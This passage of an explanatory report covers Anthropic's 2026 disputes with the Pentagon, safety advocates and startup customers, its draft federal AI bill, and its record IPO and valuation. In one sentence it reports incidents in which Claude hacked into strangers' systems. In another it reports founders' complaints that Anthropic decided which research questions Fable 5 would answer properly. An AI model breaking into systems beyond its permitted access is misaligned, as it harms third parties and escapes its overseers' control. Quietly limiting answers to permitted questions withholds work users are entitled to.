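The support lasted into the summer, and on this issue the Pentagon was closer to being isolated than Anthropic was. In April, TechNet and other trade associations filed the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) with the appeals court. In June, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief in the case before Lin, together with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and others. The America First Policy Institute says it was the only group to file a brief for the government in the appeals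 court.

Some people in the industry backed the Pentagon. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thought the Pentagon should have been even tougher. Keith Rabois, an investor whose firm was an early backer of OpenAI, called Anthropic a fraud. Partners at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to Amodei telling an elected government how to use AI. El Cronista described these critics as a minority.

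Most of the supporters were also protecting themselves. If the government could cut a company off from every military contractor because of a disagreement over terms, it could do the same to Microsoft. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that signed one of the briefs, said the industry still disagreed about who should control AI's use in weapons and surveillance, and agreed mainly that the punishment was excessive. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI had not changed their minds about Anthropic when they signed a letter in July that it wouldn't sign, because their support in the spring had never depended on liking it.

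### The petition on slowing down

Anthropic was less isolated on its central concern than on open-weight models. On July 28 it joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

Employees' signatures don't commit their employers, and a researcher at Meta who wants slower progress may have no influence over how fast Meta builds. Petitions also attract people who already agree with them, and the 1,100 signatories are a small share of the people who work at these companies. Still, they were asking for something that could slow their own careers and reduce the value of their shares, which makes them more credible than customers asking for cheaper models. The idea soon spread from staff to management. By September, OpenAI had joined Anthropic in promising to slow development,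 the promise that alarmed some of their startup customers.

The petition and the open letter only partly conflict. A person can want the government to slow down the most capable models and also want everyone to be able to download weaker ones. Amodei said in his July post that he held roughly this view.

### The companies that supply the computers

Anthropic's suppliers increased their commitments during the backlash. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the investment newsletter capefearadvisors pieced together several deals from other companies' filings. In July, the data centre builder TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky. Another company exists to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that.

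Broadcom's guarantee is better evidence of confidence than a friendly statement, because Broadcom would have to pay if the arrangement failed. But these companies were betting that Anthropic could pay its bills, and a supplier can believe that while disliking its views on regulation. Some also had little choice by July. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and breaking with the company would have damaged that investment.

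Amazon, Google and Microsoft also kept selling Claude through their clouds, even while Microsoft was limiting its own staff's use of Fable 5.

Anthropic's popularity with the public is harder to judge. An executive at a rival lab told El Cronista that customers and partners had rewarded the company for its stand against the Pentagon. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in early March, but it was already growing fast before the dispute, and most of it came from businesses.

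### The autumn quarrel with safety advocates

In October Anthropic fell out with some of its closest allies after Politico published a draft AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Mowshowitz described the draft as a variation on another federal proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some places and weaker in others. Safety advocates objected most to its limits on state laws and on the government's power to block a model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said the wording on state law was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

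There is a reasonable case for one federal law. Fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow, and a federal agency can hire experts that most states can't. A bill that Congress might pass could also do more good than a stricter one that fails. Critics answered that Anthropic was trading existing protections for weaker ones, and doing it in private.

Nathan Calvin connected the bill to other grievances. Anthropic had written to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked into strangers' systems, blaming a configuration mistake rather than a misaligned goal in the model, but later retreated from that letter. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place", which to a safety advocate sounds like a reason never to slow down. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better. He added that something would be wrong if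 nobody harshly criticised a company of Anthropic's size.

Some former allies no longer wanted to be associated with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler didn't say how many, and he has a professional interest in outside scrutiny because he co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies. Jacob Coxon made a similar point by resigning from Anthropic's research staff in September and joining the protest outside its offices on the day of the listing, where demonstrators demanded a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI on their own.

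The July critics would have disliked that demand. Coxon wants Anthropic to stop building the next Claude model, while a founder whose product depends on that model wants it to arrive on time and answer every question. Reassuring one side tends to annoy the other, so the number of Anthropic's critics is a poor measure of how badly it is behaving.

They can also hurt the company in different ways. Customers can buy elsewhere, as some did. Most safety advocates don't buy much Claude, but Anthropic drew many of its first employees from their community, and legislators listen to them when judging whether a company's bill is serious. Losing their support would affect Anthropic's hiring and its influence in Congress first, and might not show in its accounts for years.

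The two groups share one objection, that Anthropic would make decisions nobody else could check. Founders disliked Anthropic deciding in secret which research questions Fable 5 should answer properly, and safety advocates disliked a bill that would leave Anthropic to make most decisions about its own models.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, during the quarrel over the bill. The company acknowledged most of the disputes as risks, including competition with its customers, government actions and data retention. It also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which is unusual in a share offering document.

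Lawyers put almost everything that could go wrong into this part of a prospectus, because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out. A warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought the problem was. The sales figures are more useful, and they show that Anthropic, which Axios had called isolated, depended heavily on its cloud partners and a few large buyers. A quarrel with Amazon or Google would hurt it far more than one with Figma.

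The Pentagon dispute had meanwhile become a smaller threat relative to the size of Anthropic's business. Anthropic had told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about 16% of its annualised revenue in early March, but about 4% by the third quarter, when it took in $17 billion in three months. The surviving designation is also narrower than the measures behind Anthropic's estimate.

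### The first day of trading

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. It raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The first trade, at $111.50, briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The price then fell quickly. It closed just above $97, still 17% over the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

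Reports of the company's value differ. Nolan put it at about $1.76 trillion at the close, while Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put it at over $1.3 trillion with the shares at around $97. The first figure implies about 18 billion shares and the second about 13 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that staff and investors have the right to acquire later.

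Nolan reported on November 28 that Anthropic's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. With 13 billion shares, the price would be only a little below the $83 that the first investors paid. With 18 billion, it would be about $55, and they would have lost about a third of their money.

Comparing Anthropic's value with its sales is a rough way to see whether investors marked it down for its disputes. In May, before Fable 5 and the retention rule, investors valued the company at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualised revenue of $47 billion. At the offer price in November, they valued it at between $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion, depending on the share count, or 16 to 22 times the third quarter's annualised revenue of $68 billion. If there was a discount, it was at most a quarter, and slower growth and a falling market could explain all of it.

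Demand for the shares was strong, including among the public. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company had set aside up to 20% of them for ordinary investors. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the investment bank Needham rated the shares a buy and predicted a price of $150. Staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, which may have contributed to the fall from $111.50.

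Tangermann mostly listed worries about AI in general: the cost of data centres, the debt behind them, a scandal at Nvidia, and a new Congress whose members had campaigned against data centres. Tangermann did not list the complaints of startup founders. Investors may have judged that angry customers would keep paying, or they may not have thought much about it, since a good first day of trading depends on demand for the shares that day.

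The Pentagon case should give a clearer measure. When the D.C. Circuit announces whether it will rehear the case, the change in Anthropic's share price that day will show roughly how much investors think the dispute affects the company's value.
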